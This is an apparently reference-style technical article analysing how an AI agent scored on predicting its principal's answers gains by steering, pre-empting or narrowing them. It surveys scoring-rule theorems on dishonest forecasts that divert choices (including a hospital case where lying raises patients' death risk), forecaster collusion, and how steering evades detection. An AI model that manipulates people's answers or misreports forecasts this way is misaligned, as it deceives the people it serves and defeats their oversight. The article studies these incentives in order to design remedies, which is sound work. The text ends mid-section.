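# Incentives for an AI agent to shape its principal's answers until they match its predictions

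## How steering, pre-empting and narrowing an answer raise the agent's score

An AI agent may predict what its principal, the person or body whose instructions it should follow, will say. Suppose the agent's reward rises, or a penalty falls, whenever the prediction is right. The agent can then raise this agreement score by improving its forecast or by influencing the principal's answer. Influence can take three routes: steering the principal towards an answer by framing, selective information or persuasion; pre-empting her by acting, or presenting a finished default, before she has answered; and narrowing the set of answers she can give or thinks of giving. The most it can gain by influencing the answer equals the amount of information it would have got from the answer. The derivation of this limit is original to this reference and uses standard information theory. The worked cases are invented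 to show the sizes involved.

A derivation like this can show only that an incentive exists. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) informally defines an incentive as behaviour that would increase the reward a system receives in training, and gives the example of recommender systems that gain when their users become more predictable. It also warns that a system with an incentive does not necessarily act on it.

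### Entropy and the logarithmic score

The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. That is 0 bits for a certain event, 1 bit for heads on a fair coin, and 2 bits for an event with a one-in-four chance. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of only 0.286 bits, because its result is rarely surprising. Entropy is also roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to learn the outcome. If a diner orders one of four dishes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy of the choice is 1.75 bits, and a waiter who asks about the dishes from most to least likely needs 1.75 questions on average.

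The logarithmic score is measured in the same unit. The agent assigns a probability to every possible answer, and once the principal has answered, it receives log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual answer. A certain forecast that proves right scores 0, a fifty-fifty forecast scores −1, and a confident forecast that proves wrong receives a large negative score. Dawid and Musio (2014) write the rule as a penalty in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*. They show that a forecaster minimises its expected penalty only by reporting what it believes, and that this expected penalty is then the entropy of the outcome. *Entropy and Belief Networks* (2013) gives the same result as a payoff, with the sign reversed. Dawid and Musio's forecaster plays against Nature, which reveals an outcome that the forecast did not affect, whereas an agent that talks with its principal can influence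 the answer.

Write Y for the principal's answer and X for everything the agent knows beforehand. The best expected score is then −H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. An agent whose stated probabilities are off loses something more, which Dawid and Musio call the discrepancy:

expected penalty = H(Y|X) + discrepancy

An agent can forecast better by shrinking the discrepancy or by adding to X, for example by learning more about the principal. Influencing the principal lowers H(Y|X) by changing Y itself. If the agent makes one answer certain, H(Y|X) falls to zero and the score rises to its maximum of 0, so the agent gains the original H(Y|X). That is also the average amount of information it would have received from the answer had it not influenced it. The incentive is therefore largest when the answer is most uncertain. The agent can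 gain at most 1 bit on a yes-or-no question and almost 10 bits on a choice among a thousand equally likely instructions.

The agent's gain exactly equals the information it acquires only under the logarithmic score. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) asked how much a piece of extra knowledge improves the best possible prediction. They required that discarding irrelevant detail about the thing predicted must not make the knowledge look more useful. With three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic score meets this requirement, up to a constant factor, and the value of the knowledge then equals its mutual information with the outcome (the resulting fall in entropy). With two outcomes, other scores also qualify. Other proper scores still create an incentive in the same direction. Dawid and Musio note that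 for any proper score the best expected penalty is a concave function of the probabilities and acts as a form of entropy. For the Brier score, a squared-error rule, this penalty is p(1−p) for a two-way answer, which also falls to zero as the answer becomes certain.

### Content and noise

People misspeak, misread the question and click the wrong button, so some of the uncertainty in an answer has nothing to do with what they want. Let W be what the principal wants. The uncertainty then splits into two parts:

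H(Y|X) = I(Y;W|X) + H(Y|W,X)

The term I(Y;W|X) is content, the number of bits the answer reveals about the wish beyond what the agent already knew. The term H(Y|W,X) is noise, the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even for someone who knew the wish.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this same split for the opposite purpose. Their robot learns a person's preferences by showing two or more possible movements and asking which is best, and it picks the question with the largest content. The split matters because a rival method considered only how uncertain the robot was about the reply. They prove that the best possible question under that method is one whose options are all identical, because the reply is then as unpredictable as it can be, even though it reveals nothing. In a milder case, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether the person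 would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) makes the same point about such a question, noting that any set of preferences would explain the reply equally well.

Two questions compared by Bıyık and colleagues show that an agreement score leaves out how much a reply reveals about what the person wants. In the first, she is equally likely to pick either option whatever her preferences. In the second, half of her possible preferences lead almost certainly to one option and the other half to the other. The robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the reply in both cases, but only the second reply would tell it anything about her preferences. An agent on the logarithmic score expects −1 from either question and gains the same 1 bit by making the reply certain.

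Removing noise from the principal's answers while leaving their content intact helps her say more exactly what she means. Removing the content makes her redundant, in that the agent still consults her but learns nothing from her answers. Content can also fall for a good reason, because an agent that already knows her wishes well learns little from her answers. The two cases differ in H(W|X,Y), the uncertainty about her wish that remains after the answer. Knowing her better lowers this uncertainty, while steering her raises it. The agreement score still goes up under steering because it contains no term for the wish.

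### The three routes in figures

For example, a principal faces a choice between A and B, and the agent knows nothing about her in particular. Of people in her position, 60% want A and 40% want B, and 20% of answers are slips in which the person names the option she does not want. The principal therefore answers A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and an agent that always predicts A is right 56% of the time. The entropy of the answer is 0.990 bits. Slips account for 0.722 of these, so the answer gives 0.268 bits of information about which option she wants.

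Suppose the agent can now act in one of three ways. It can ask a clarifying question that removes all slips. It can steer people through framing, selective information or persuasion, so that 95% answer A regardless of what they want. Or it can pre-empt the answer by presenting A as already done, in which case nobody slips, but 70% of those who want B leave that default in place.

Suppose there are four options, wanted by 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people, and nobody chooses by mistake. The agent narrows the choice by offering only the first two. People who wanted one of the others split between the first and second options four to three, in proportion to those options' popularity.

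| Situation | Match rate | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Noise (bits) | Information about the wish (bits) | Answers that name the person's own wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, left alone | 56% | 0.990 | 0.722 | 0.268 | 80% |
| After a clarifying question | 60% | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 | 100% |
| Steered to A | 95% | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 | 59% |
| Pre-empted with A | 88% | 0.529 | 0.353 | 0.177 | 72% |
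| Four options, all offered | 40% | 1.846 | 0 | 1.846 | 100% |
| Four options, two offered | 57% | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.690 | 70% |

(The best expected score is the entropy with a minus sign. Rounding explains the rows where noise and information do not add up exactly.)

The clarifying question helps the principal a lot but barely raises the agent's score. It reduces noise by 0.722 bits but increases content by 0.703 bits, because an answer free of slips depends more closely on a wish the agent does not know. The agent's net gain is 0.019 bits, while steering gains it 0.703 bits, nearly forty times as much. If the wishes were split evenly between A and B, the agent would gain nothing from the clarifying question, because the answer would have an entropy of 1 bit with or without slips.

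Steering also lowers the noise term, from 0.722 to 0.286 bits, because the answers become steadier, even though they no longer depend on the wish. A fall in noise is therefore no proof of help by itself. The agent's score also doesn't depend on which option it steers towards. If it had moved 95% of people to B, the minority wish, its score would have been the same, but 41% of answers would have named the person's own wish instead of 59%. A reward for favourable or easily met requests would lead the agent to push people towards those requests, whereas an agreement score leads it to push towards whichever answer it can make certain with the least effort, which may well be the one most people would have given anyway.

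Pre-empting an answer with a default raises the agent's score without persuading anyone. Compared with the clarified answer, which is also free of slips, a default of A raises the match rate from 60% to 88% and the score by 0.442 bits. Everybody who says B still means it, but 32% of those who leave A standing wanted B, and the agent cannot tell which ones. A default of B would also have raised the score, with a match rate of 82% and an entropy of 0.680 bits, even though most people want A. These figures assume that 70% of people leave a default in place when they want the other answer, and the real share would have to be measured. The calculation also covers an agent that acts before anybody has been asked, provided that the score counts silence as agreement.

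If someone removed the preset option and asked the question openly, noise would fall by 0.353 bits and content would rise by 0.794 bits. The agent would lose its gain, and its score would return to −0.971. An agent scored this way therefore has a reason to keep the preset option or restore it.

With narrowing, 30% of people can no longer name what they want, and their forced choices add noise. The score still rises by 0.861 bits, because content falls by more than noise grows. An agent that also chooses the questions can raise its score further without changing anyone's answers, since it gets the maximum score of 0 on any question whose answer it already knows. Bıyık and colleagues' robot instead looks for questions whose answers it cannot predict but which the person can answer with confidence.

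These results do not depend on using the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score, the lowest expected penalty is 0.246 when the answer is left alone, 0.240 after clarification, 0.106 after pre-empting and 0.048 after steering. Counting correct guesses gives the same order.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) presents a related case from the literature on decision-making, in which the agent forecasts the results of the principal's options and the principal then chooses. The principal wants a particular outcome, which option one brings about with probability 0.5 and option two with probability 0.25. Honest forecasts lead her to choose option one, which gives the agent an expected score of −1 bit. If the agent instead claims that option one succeeds only 20% of the time, she chooses option two, and the agent's expected score rises to −0.811 bits because a 25% chance is easier to forecast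 than an even one. This halves her chance of getting the outcome she wants. The agent here forecasts an outcome rather than the principal's own words, but it still gains because the event it predicts is less uncertain.

Hudson also trained small networks in an artificial setting with eight options and eight outcomes, using a training signal that took into account how each forecast affected the principal's choice. Without a countermeasure, the networks became most accurate about whichever option she took and less accurate about the options as a whole. Her benefit also stopped rising earlier, and at a lower level, than under the alternative Hudson proposes. Hudson deliberately designed the setup so that training could find the incentive, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would find it.

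The table treats W as a fixed wish that exists before the agent does anything, which is questionable because persuasion can change the wish as well as the answer. If 95% of people come to want A sincerely and then say so, the entropy of the answer is again 0.286 bits and the score is identical. All 0.286 bits are now information about the new wish, and none are about the old one. Whether the principal has lost anything depends on which wish one thinks should count, and information theory can't settle that.

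### What greater capability does to the incentive

A more capable agent predicts better and, presumably, persuades better. These pull in opposite directions.

The result of Jiao and colleagues implies that extra evidence about the principal raises the agent's best expected score by the mutual information between the evidence and the answer, given what the agent already knew. The evidence reduces what the agent could still gain by making the answer certain by the same amount. In the two-option case after clarification, a clue that points to the right wish 90% of the time reduces the uncertainty in the answer from 0.971 to 0.458 bits. Steering 95% of people to A leaves 0.286 bits with or without the clue, so the clue reduces the gain from steering from 0.685 bits to 0.172. If the effort of steering is equivalent to 0.3 bits of score, steering is worthwhile for the agent only without the clue.

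Better persuasion can undo this. If the agent can steer 99% of people and not 95%, the uncertainty after steering falls to 0.081 bits, and the good predictor gains 0.378 bits, which is more than the effort costs. The effort itself may also fall with skill. In general, steering pays when

H(Y|X) before − H(Y|X) after > cost

Prediction affects the first term, while persuasion affects the second term and the cost. The mathematics does not determine whether prediction or persuasion improves faster, and this may vary with the kind of question.

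It is unsafe to count on prediction alone to remove the incentive, for three further reasons. First, the principal can make slips when she states her wish, W, so even full knowledge of W would leave 0.722 bits of uncertainty when the agent leaves her answer alone, which it could remove by controlling the answer. Second, the agent could use that knowledge harmlessly to guide her to say what she means, but making her certain to give a wrong answer would raise its score just as much. Third, an agent that decides when to consult will tend to ask about the matters it cannot predict. The average question then gets easier for it to predict, but the questions it actually asks stay hard, and those are the ones where steering raises its score.

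The figures so far concern a single answer. If an intervention changes someone's habits of answering, the agent gains at every later question but makes the effort only once. At 0.172 bits a question, the total gain outweighs an effort equivalent to one bit by the sixth question. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes in general terms that optimising over a long horizon gives a system more opportunities for manipulation. A myopic agent, one that gives no weight to later rewards, would not count these later gains, although it could still benefit from steering the current answer.

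### When steering does not pay

The most obvious obstacle to steering is that persuasion takes time and messages. If the agent's reward penalizes those, a gain of a fraction of a bit may not be worth it. The agent has little to gain when the principal is already nearly predictable. When she has a strong wish and a ready answer, moving her takes more effort, and the people who are hardest to move are often those whose answers contain the most information. Such a penalty is less likely to deter pre-empting, because setting a default can take the agent less effort than asking.

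The risk of detection adds an expected loss equal to the chance of discovery times the penalty. In the two-option case, steering gains the agent 0.703 bits, so with a 5% chance of discovery the penalty must exceed 14 bits for steering to lower the agent's expected score. A record of 95% matches will not raise the chance of discovery much, because an excellent forecaster would achieve the same rate. In an experiment with people, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that a system's accuracy rose because the participants adapted to its predictions, although the system never updated them. Its discussion warns that onlookers may mistake such a rise for growing capability. A better check is to put the same question to some principals who have not seen the agent's framing or default. If 56% of them say A, compared with 95% of those who have seen it, a few dozen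 answers are enough to reveal the difference. This check is impossible for a question that arises once, for one person, because there is no comparison group.

The remaining remedy is to reward the agent for getting informative answers. Bıyık and colleagues show that this can be done in a working system. Their robot maximises the content of the answer minus a penalty for asking, and they prove that it should stop exactly when no remaining question's content would outweigh its penalty. In simulations it learned faster than the rival method, and users found its questions easier. For the two-option cases in the table, ranking by content puts the clarifying question first and steering last, whereas the agreement score puts steering first and the clarifying question third, barely ahead of leaving the answer alone.

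Mixing the two rewards takes more care. Suppose a designer adds to the logarithmic score a bonus of λ for each bit of content. The expected total is

(λ − 1) × content − noise

At λ = 1 the content term vanishes and the agent's score depends only on noise. Steering everybody to a single answer then scores as well as asking a perfect clarifying question, since neither leaves any noise. Content raises the score only when λ is above 1. Even then, steering can score higher than leaving the answer alone. If the agent cannot remove the slips, steering 95% of people to A is the better of the two options unless λ exceeds about 2.6, because steering also removes noise that the agent cannot remove any other way.

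Such a bonus is also only as accurate as its model of the person, because computing an answer's information content requires an assumption about how answers depend on wishes. *Asking Easy Questions* assumes that the person usually picks the option she likes best, which is reasonable for a robot that only chooses which movements to show. An agent that steers the answers changes how they depend on wishes. If the calculation is still based on candid answers with a 20% chance of a slip, the bonus will count an expected 0.268 bits about the wish in the next answer when the true figure is zero.

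## Proofs about forecasters who can affect what they forecast

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecaster cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes this, and that McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956. Theorists have worked out what happens when the assumption fails, mostly for forecasts of events and of the outcomes a decision would have, and have proposed ways to restore the incentive to be honest. Two of these methods also work for predictions of a principal's answers, but only under extra conditions.

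### How influence breaks a proper score

Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports the probabilities p when the true ones are q. The rule is proper if no report scores higher than the honest one, S(q, q), and strictly proper if every other report scores lower. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, start from a 2007 theorem by Gneiting and Raftery, according to which every proper rule has the form

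S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p) · (q − p)

where G is a convex (bowl-shaped) function and g is its slope. An honest forecaster reports p = q, so the last term drops out and the expected score is G(q). This is the generalised entropy from the previous section with its sign reversed, so it is highest where one outcome is certain.

That does no harm while q is fixed. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this effect with a function f, where f(p) gives the true probabilities once the forecaster has announced p. A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after people have heard it. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score when its own effect is included. Performatively optimal forecasts are almost never fixed points.

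Suppose a person will choose A with probability 70% if she hears a forecast of 70%, and each point added to the forecast raises that probability by 0.3 points. The only self-consistent forecast is then 70%, and its expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.210. A forecast of 85% raises the probability to 74.5%, so the forecast is 10.5 points too high. Its expected penalty is still only 0.201, the lowest any forecast can reach, because her choice is less uncertain, which lowers the penalty by more than the error raises it.

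The reason becomes visible if one asks how the score changes when the forecaster raises p slightly. With two outcomes, the rate of change is

g′(p) · (f(p) − p) + g(p) · f′(p)

The term containing f(p) − p rewards accuracy and is zero at a fixed point, so only the term containing f′(p), which rewards influence, remains there. A fixed point can therefore be optimal only if the influence term is also zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this has probability zero for smooth functions f drawn at random under mild conditions. The result excludes forecasts that rule out an outcome entirely.

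They also show that, under the quadratic score, the error cannot exceed the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from an even split. The example above reaches this limit (0.3 × 35 points = 10.5 points). In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly drawn influence, the optimal forecast was on average 0.100 from the truth, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. These errors are too large to ignore, even though the cases are toy ones.

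Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but only if the stakes vary exponentially across the range of forecasts. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the two-outcome model and shows that they allow a simple class of rules to discourage manipulation.

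Even a perfectly accurate forecaster would still have part of the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run would match it. Under the logarithmic score (in natural logarithms throughout this section unless bits are mentioned), 10% and 90% both earn −0.325 on average and 60% earns −0.673. A forecaster limited to these three honest forecasts would therefore avoid 60%, but it would score no better with 10% than with 90%, even though a run is much less likely after a forecast of 10%.

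### Forecasts that guide a choice

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that asking for a separate forecast for each thing the principal might do does not solve the problem. A forecast changes the outcome through her reaction, so one that already assumes a particular reaction cannot change the outcome that way. But the forecaster can still influence which option she takes, and that is enough to make the method fail.

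Their example is the one given earlier in bits, where the outcome the principal wants has a 0.5 chance under option one and a 0.25 chance under option two. In natural logarithms, the forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693 if it is honest, and −0.562 if it diverts her to option two by falsely claiming that option one has a 20% chance.

The theorem generalises the example. As Hudson restates it, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee honesty about the best option when a single forecaster advises a principal who always takes the option that looks best to her. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes makes no difference. Suppose there are two outcomes and the rule is also strictly proper. Then G is lowest at an even split and rises equally on both sides, so an honest forecaster expects a higher score from a 25% chance than from a 50% chance, although the principal prefers the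 50%.

Hudson adds an example from intensive care to show the harm this could cause. A hospital unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient dies in 90% of cases without the extra care and in 20% of cases with it. No forecast can be accurate, because a forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the closest a forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care, so these patients go without it and 90% of them die.

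Asking for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without, does not protect these patients. If the forecaster honestly reports a 20% risk of death with the care and 90% without it, the unit provides the care, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.500. If the forecaster instead claims that more than 90% would die even with the care, the unit withholds it, and the honest 90% forecast for that case has an expected score of −0.325. The false claim raises the forecaster's expected score by 0.175 and the patients' risk of death from 20% to 90%.

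Hudson describes the drawbacks of two known ways around the theorem. The principal can drop symmetry and reward the forecaster according to how much she values the result, but then someone has to write down what she values. She can also choose at random, giving every option some chance, so that the forecaster may be scored on any of its predictions, but a hospital, for example, cannot easily promise to withhold care from some patients at random.

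### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy keeps the symmetric rule and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster reports the probabilities of the outcomes for every option. If the two disagree about an option, the principal uses the report whose predicted outcomes she prefers, then chooses the option that looks best. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives an ordinary proper score for its report on the chosen option, minus the other forecaster's score. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The resulting scores always sum to zero.

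Applied to the example with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, the rule gives these expected scores:

| Reports | Option taken | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | One | 0 | 0 |
| First claims 20% for option one | One | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| Both claim 20% for option one | Two | 0 | 0 |
| First claims 90% for option two | Two | −1.191 | +1.191 |

A forecaster used to gain by diverting the principal to option two, because its outcome is easier to predict. That outcome is now easier for both forecasters to predict, so diverting the principal gives neither an advantage. A forecaster can win only by describing the chosen option more accurately than its rival, and one that reports honestly will win or tie.

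The proof rules out the dishonest outcomes one at a time. Hudson first shows that every forecaster expects a score of zero in any equilibrium, meaning a situation where nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Suppose the forecasters overstate an inferior option until the principal takes it. One of them can then report honestly on that option without changing the principal's choice, because she still relies on the other's inflated report, and so scores more than zero. Suppose instead that they understate the best option, as in the third row of the table. Either can report honestly, which brings the principal back to option one and scores 0.223. Since a forecaster can gain in both situations, neither is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, then, the principal takes her preferred option and all the forecasts for it are honest.

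Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that achieves the same result as this solution for all consistent preferences must be zero-sum, apart from an added term that the forecaster's own report cannot change. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that designers would have to build them in. The proof does not cover asymmetric rules, such as payment according to the principal's own valuation.

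The guarantee depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. The most demanding is that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose the second forecaster wrongly believes that option two succeeds 5% of the time, while the first knows that the figure is 25%. If both report what they believe, the principal takes option one and they tie. If the first forecaster instead claims 51% for option two, the principal takes option two, and the first forecaster beats its rival by 0.084 on average, because 51% scores better than 5% under the logarithmic score when the true probability is 25%. A forecaster can therefore gain by influencing the choice when it knows something its rival does not. Hudson's toy experiments did not produce dishonesty when the forecasters disagreed, but a proof for unequal knowledge is left to future work.

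The theorem also assumes equilibrium play, which matters for collusion. If both forecasters claim 20% for option one, each scores zero, just as they would by being honest. Two systems with some outside reason to prefer option two could therefore bring it about without lowering their scores. The theorem excludes this only because each would gain by deviating, which seems a weak protection if the two are copies of one model trained in the same way. Cooperation can also help the principal. Hudson shows that if she averages the reports of three or more forecasters, they may all understate how good the best option is without any one of them being able to correct the average alone, but a group acting together could correct it and improve their scores.

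The options also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants without saying which dish they would order. A forecaster could still influence the order, for instance by leading the diner to pick something cheap with a prediction that they will not enjoy the meal. Splitting the options more finely reduces this influence, and the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

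### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

An older proposal removes the influence by rewarding only answers that nobody reads. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. On a small, random share of occasions, which they call erasures, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and the episode ends before people read the answer.

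Suppose E is the event that the oracle's answer, o, is erased before anyone reads it, and F is the quantity the oracle is asked to predict. The oracle's reward is the score S(F, o) if E occurs and zero otherwise, so its best answer is the expected value of F given E. That value doesn't depend on o, because nobody reads o when E occurs. The oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating its readers, since its reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

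The most obvious drawback is that the oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it takes 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training examples, and the principal gets no answer to those 1,000 questions. The questions must also be precise enough for an automatic system to score, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate that system. The protection can fail if an erasure leads the principal to ask a second oracle the same question, because the first may then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

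A subtler drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have made 6 if the forecast went unread made 7.8 after the oracle published its correct forecast for that case. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

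Whether this matters depends on the question. An investor needs to know what will happen after publication. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about coming dangers wants people to act on the warning and so make it false. It also describes a variant in which the erasures occur only in the system's planning model, so nobody has to discard real answers. The protection then depends on that model rather than on real erasures.

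### What must hold for a principal's answers

The mathematics of Oesterheld and colleagues does not depend on what kind of event is forecast, so the outcomes can be the possible answers to a question, and f can describe how the principal's answers shift when she hears the agent's prediction. Their results apply unchanged if the agent announces its prediction before she answers, the list of answers is finite, and the score is strictly proper. Most instructions allow more than two answers, so no proper score would keep the announced predictions accurate.

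An agent can usually influence the answer by means other than its forecast, and then the result changes. Suppose it keeps its forecast private and influences the answer only through the wording of the question or a preset default. An honest forecast then scores best, with an expected score of G(q), where q is the answer probabilities that the wording or default produces. The agent therefore does best to choose the wording or default that makes the answer most predictable. Checking its forecasts against the answers would find nothing wrong, because a proper score does not discourage influencing the answer as long as the forecast is honest.

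Zero-sum scoring can cancel the gain from steering if two forecasters make the same forecast. In the two-option case worked out earlier, an agent that steers people from a 56% to a 95% chance of saying A gains 0.703 bits on its own. If a rival's score is subtracted from the agent's, and the rival does not know about the steering and still forecasts 56%, the agent scores 0.567 bits more than the rival and so keeps most of the gain. Cancelling the gain requires that, before forecasting, the rival sees everything the principal saw and can judge its effect as well as the agent can. Both then forecast 95%, and the gain is zero. Even then, steering does not lower the agent's score, so any other advantage, such as the effort saved by presenting a default, would be enough to give it a reason to steer.

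The other half of Hudson's theorem, in which the principal gets the option she prefers, applies less well here. The options would have to be different ways of asking her the question, and the outcomes would be her answers. She would then need a preference among probability distributions of her own answers. But she presumably cares whether the answers depend on her wishes, and their distribution does not show this, as with the two evenly split questions in the previous section. She therefore could not use the forecasts to choose a wording, even if they were honest.

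One of Hudson's own shortcuts contains an agreement score. To find the best option with a single comparison, the principal asks a forecaster which option she will choose and then compares that option with all the rest. The forecaster earns an ordinary score for being right. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* acknowledges this in its discussion, which mentions that the proof needs a prediction outside the zero-sum contest. In theory this is harmless, because the comparison leads her to the best option whatever the forecaster said, but it would not be harmless if she tended to go along with predictions of her choices.

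Scoring unread forecasts works better for predicting a principal's answers than for predicting outcomes. Her reply settles the score at once, so nobody has to wait for events to unfold. The difference between the read and unread cases also becomes an advantage, because the answer worth predicting is the one she would give without the agent's influence. On the scored occasions, the agent must have no way to change the probabilities of her answer. This requires hiding the prediction and also having someone else ask the question, in wording the agent cannot choose, with no default option and without counting silence as agreement.

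The influence of earlier conversations is harder to exclude. If the agent has already changed how the principal tends to answer, her replies remain easy to predict even when it is absent. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by ending each episode before anyone reads the answer, so that the oracle has no stake in later episodes. For the same approach to work with a long-serving assistant, it too would have to have no stake in later episodes.

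Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, which restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers, does not help here because people still read every answer. It is meant to stop an oracle from persuading people to release it from confinement. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against using it for questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely possibility likely, and "What will you choose?" can be such a question.

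### Whether a system trained only to predict would seek influence

The theorems show which behaviour scores best, but not whether training would produce a system that behaves that way. AI safety researchers disagree about that, and their dispute mostly concerns pure predictors, such as a language model trained only to guess the next word.

Hudson lists four ways in which such influence could arise even if nobody trains for it:

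- The model may search through possible predictions and pick the one with the highest expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error) may select among models. Examples are population-based training, which copies the better-scoring models, and competition between firms.
- A model trained only on past data may generalise in an unwanted way once it works in a setting where its predictions have effects.
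- Developers may come to build powerful models by a method that does not rely on gradient updates at all.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, but they assume that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. They study how to use such a predictor safely. They argue that prediction is a simple objective, and therefore the easiest one they know of to get a trained model to adopt. But they acknowledge that a language model might instead be an agent that maximises its predictive accuracy over the long run, and they say that one can infer nothing about how a model will behave outside its training data from knowing only that it was trained to predict.

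Byrnes describes a more specific mechanism in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, a post he labels as brainstorming. A system fills in the blank in a sentence naming a promising material for solar cells, and its operators then feed it articles about that material. Suppose articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and articles about hematite tend to be clear. A system that judges whole continuations by their coherence may prefer hematite because the text that follows will be easier to predict. Its answer then depends partly on the answer's effects, although its training rewarded it only for predicting the next word.

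A commenter named interstice objected on two grounds. First, a system with consistent probabilities would name pyrite only as often as the probability it assigns to pyrite, however odd the articles that follow. Second, gradient descent moves a model only towards the text it observed. If the model predicts a law about potatoes and the text is about corn, training makes "corn" more likely. An unlikely word that would make the next page easy to predict counts as an error, so training discourages it.

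Byrnes agreed that the preference for hematite would be illogical but thought it could still occur. Predicting the next word well often requires a guess about where the text is heading, so training rewards looking ahead. A system that looks ahead with imperfect rules of thumb might wrongly lower the probability of an answer because it leads to an unlikely continuation, when it should have raised its estimate of the continuation. This error would be a side effect of useful habits, not something the training signal favours. Byrnes offered no experiment, and interstice replied that recent systems did not seem to behave this way.

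The objection holds for ordinary supervised training. The data are already fixed, so the update includes only the accuracy term from the formula for the score's rate of change and leaves out the influence term, g(p) · f′(p). Oesterheld and colleagues similarly prove that if each round of training treats the previous round's outcomes as given, the forecasts settle, under suitable conditions, at a fixed point that depends on where they started and not on which fixed point scores best.

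That removes the incentive to influence the outcome, but the forecasts still influence it. In the bank example, retraining this way moves an initial forecast of 50% down to 10%, and one of 70% up to 90%. A forecast of 60% is also a fixed point, but even a small deviation from it grows with each round. The principal's answers could become more predictable through the same kind of feedback, even if no part of the training rewarded that.

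The objection also depends on supervised training, so it does not cover methods that try out outputs on people and reinforce those followed by a high score. These methods do not separate the accuracy term from the influence term. An agent trained this way on an agreement score, with live answers from its principal, receives credit for every match, including those it caused.

When a model is trained on fixed data and then used among people, the open question is how it generalises, which is the third route on Hudson's list. The discussion in *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* doubts that training a model only on data its predictions cannot affect will produce the right incentives when its predictions can affect outcomes. A model that ignores its own influence and one that would exploit it fit such data equally well, because they behave alike when they have no influence.

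## Formal models of agents that can change what people want

The theorems about forecasters show how influence affects a score, but they do not model how an agent's actions reach the principal or what happens if her wishes change along with her answers. Causal influence diagrams trace the routes by which an action can affect a score, and dynamic reward models let the principal's standards change as the agent acts. Researchers developed both mainly for recommender systems and assistants, so applying them to an agreement score takes some inference.

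### The arrow that creates the incentive

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph without loops whose nodes are the agent's decisions, the utilities it maximises, and other facts about the world. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

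Suppose an agent books a trip for its principal, who can go by train or by plane. Before she answers, the agent decides how to present the two options and records a forecast of her choice. A diagram of this situation has four nodes: her wish, the agent's decision, her answer, and a score for how well the forecast and her answer agree. Arrows run from her wish to her answer and from her answer to the score. Arrows also run from the agent's decision to the score, because the score depends on the forecast, and to her answer, because her answer depends on the presentation.

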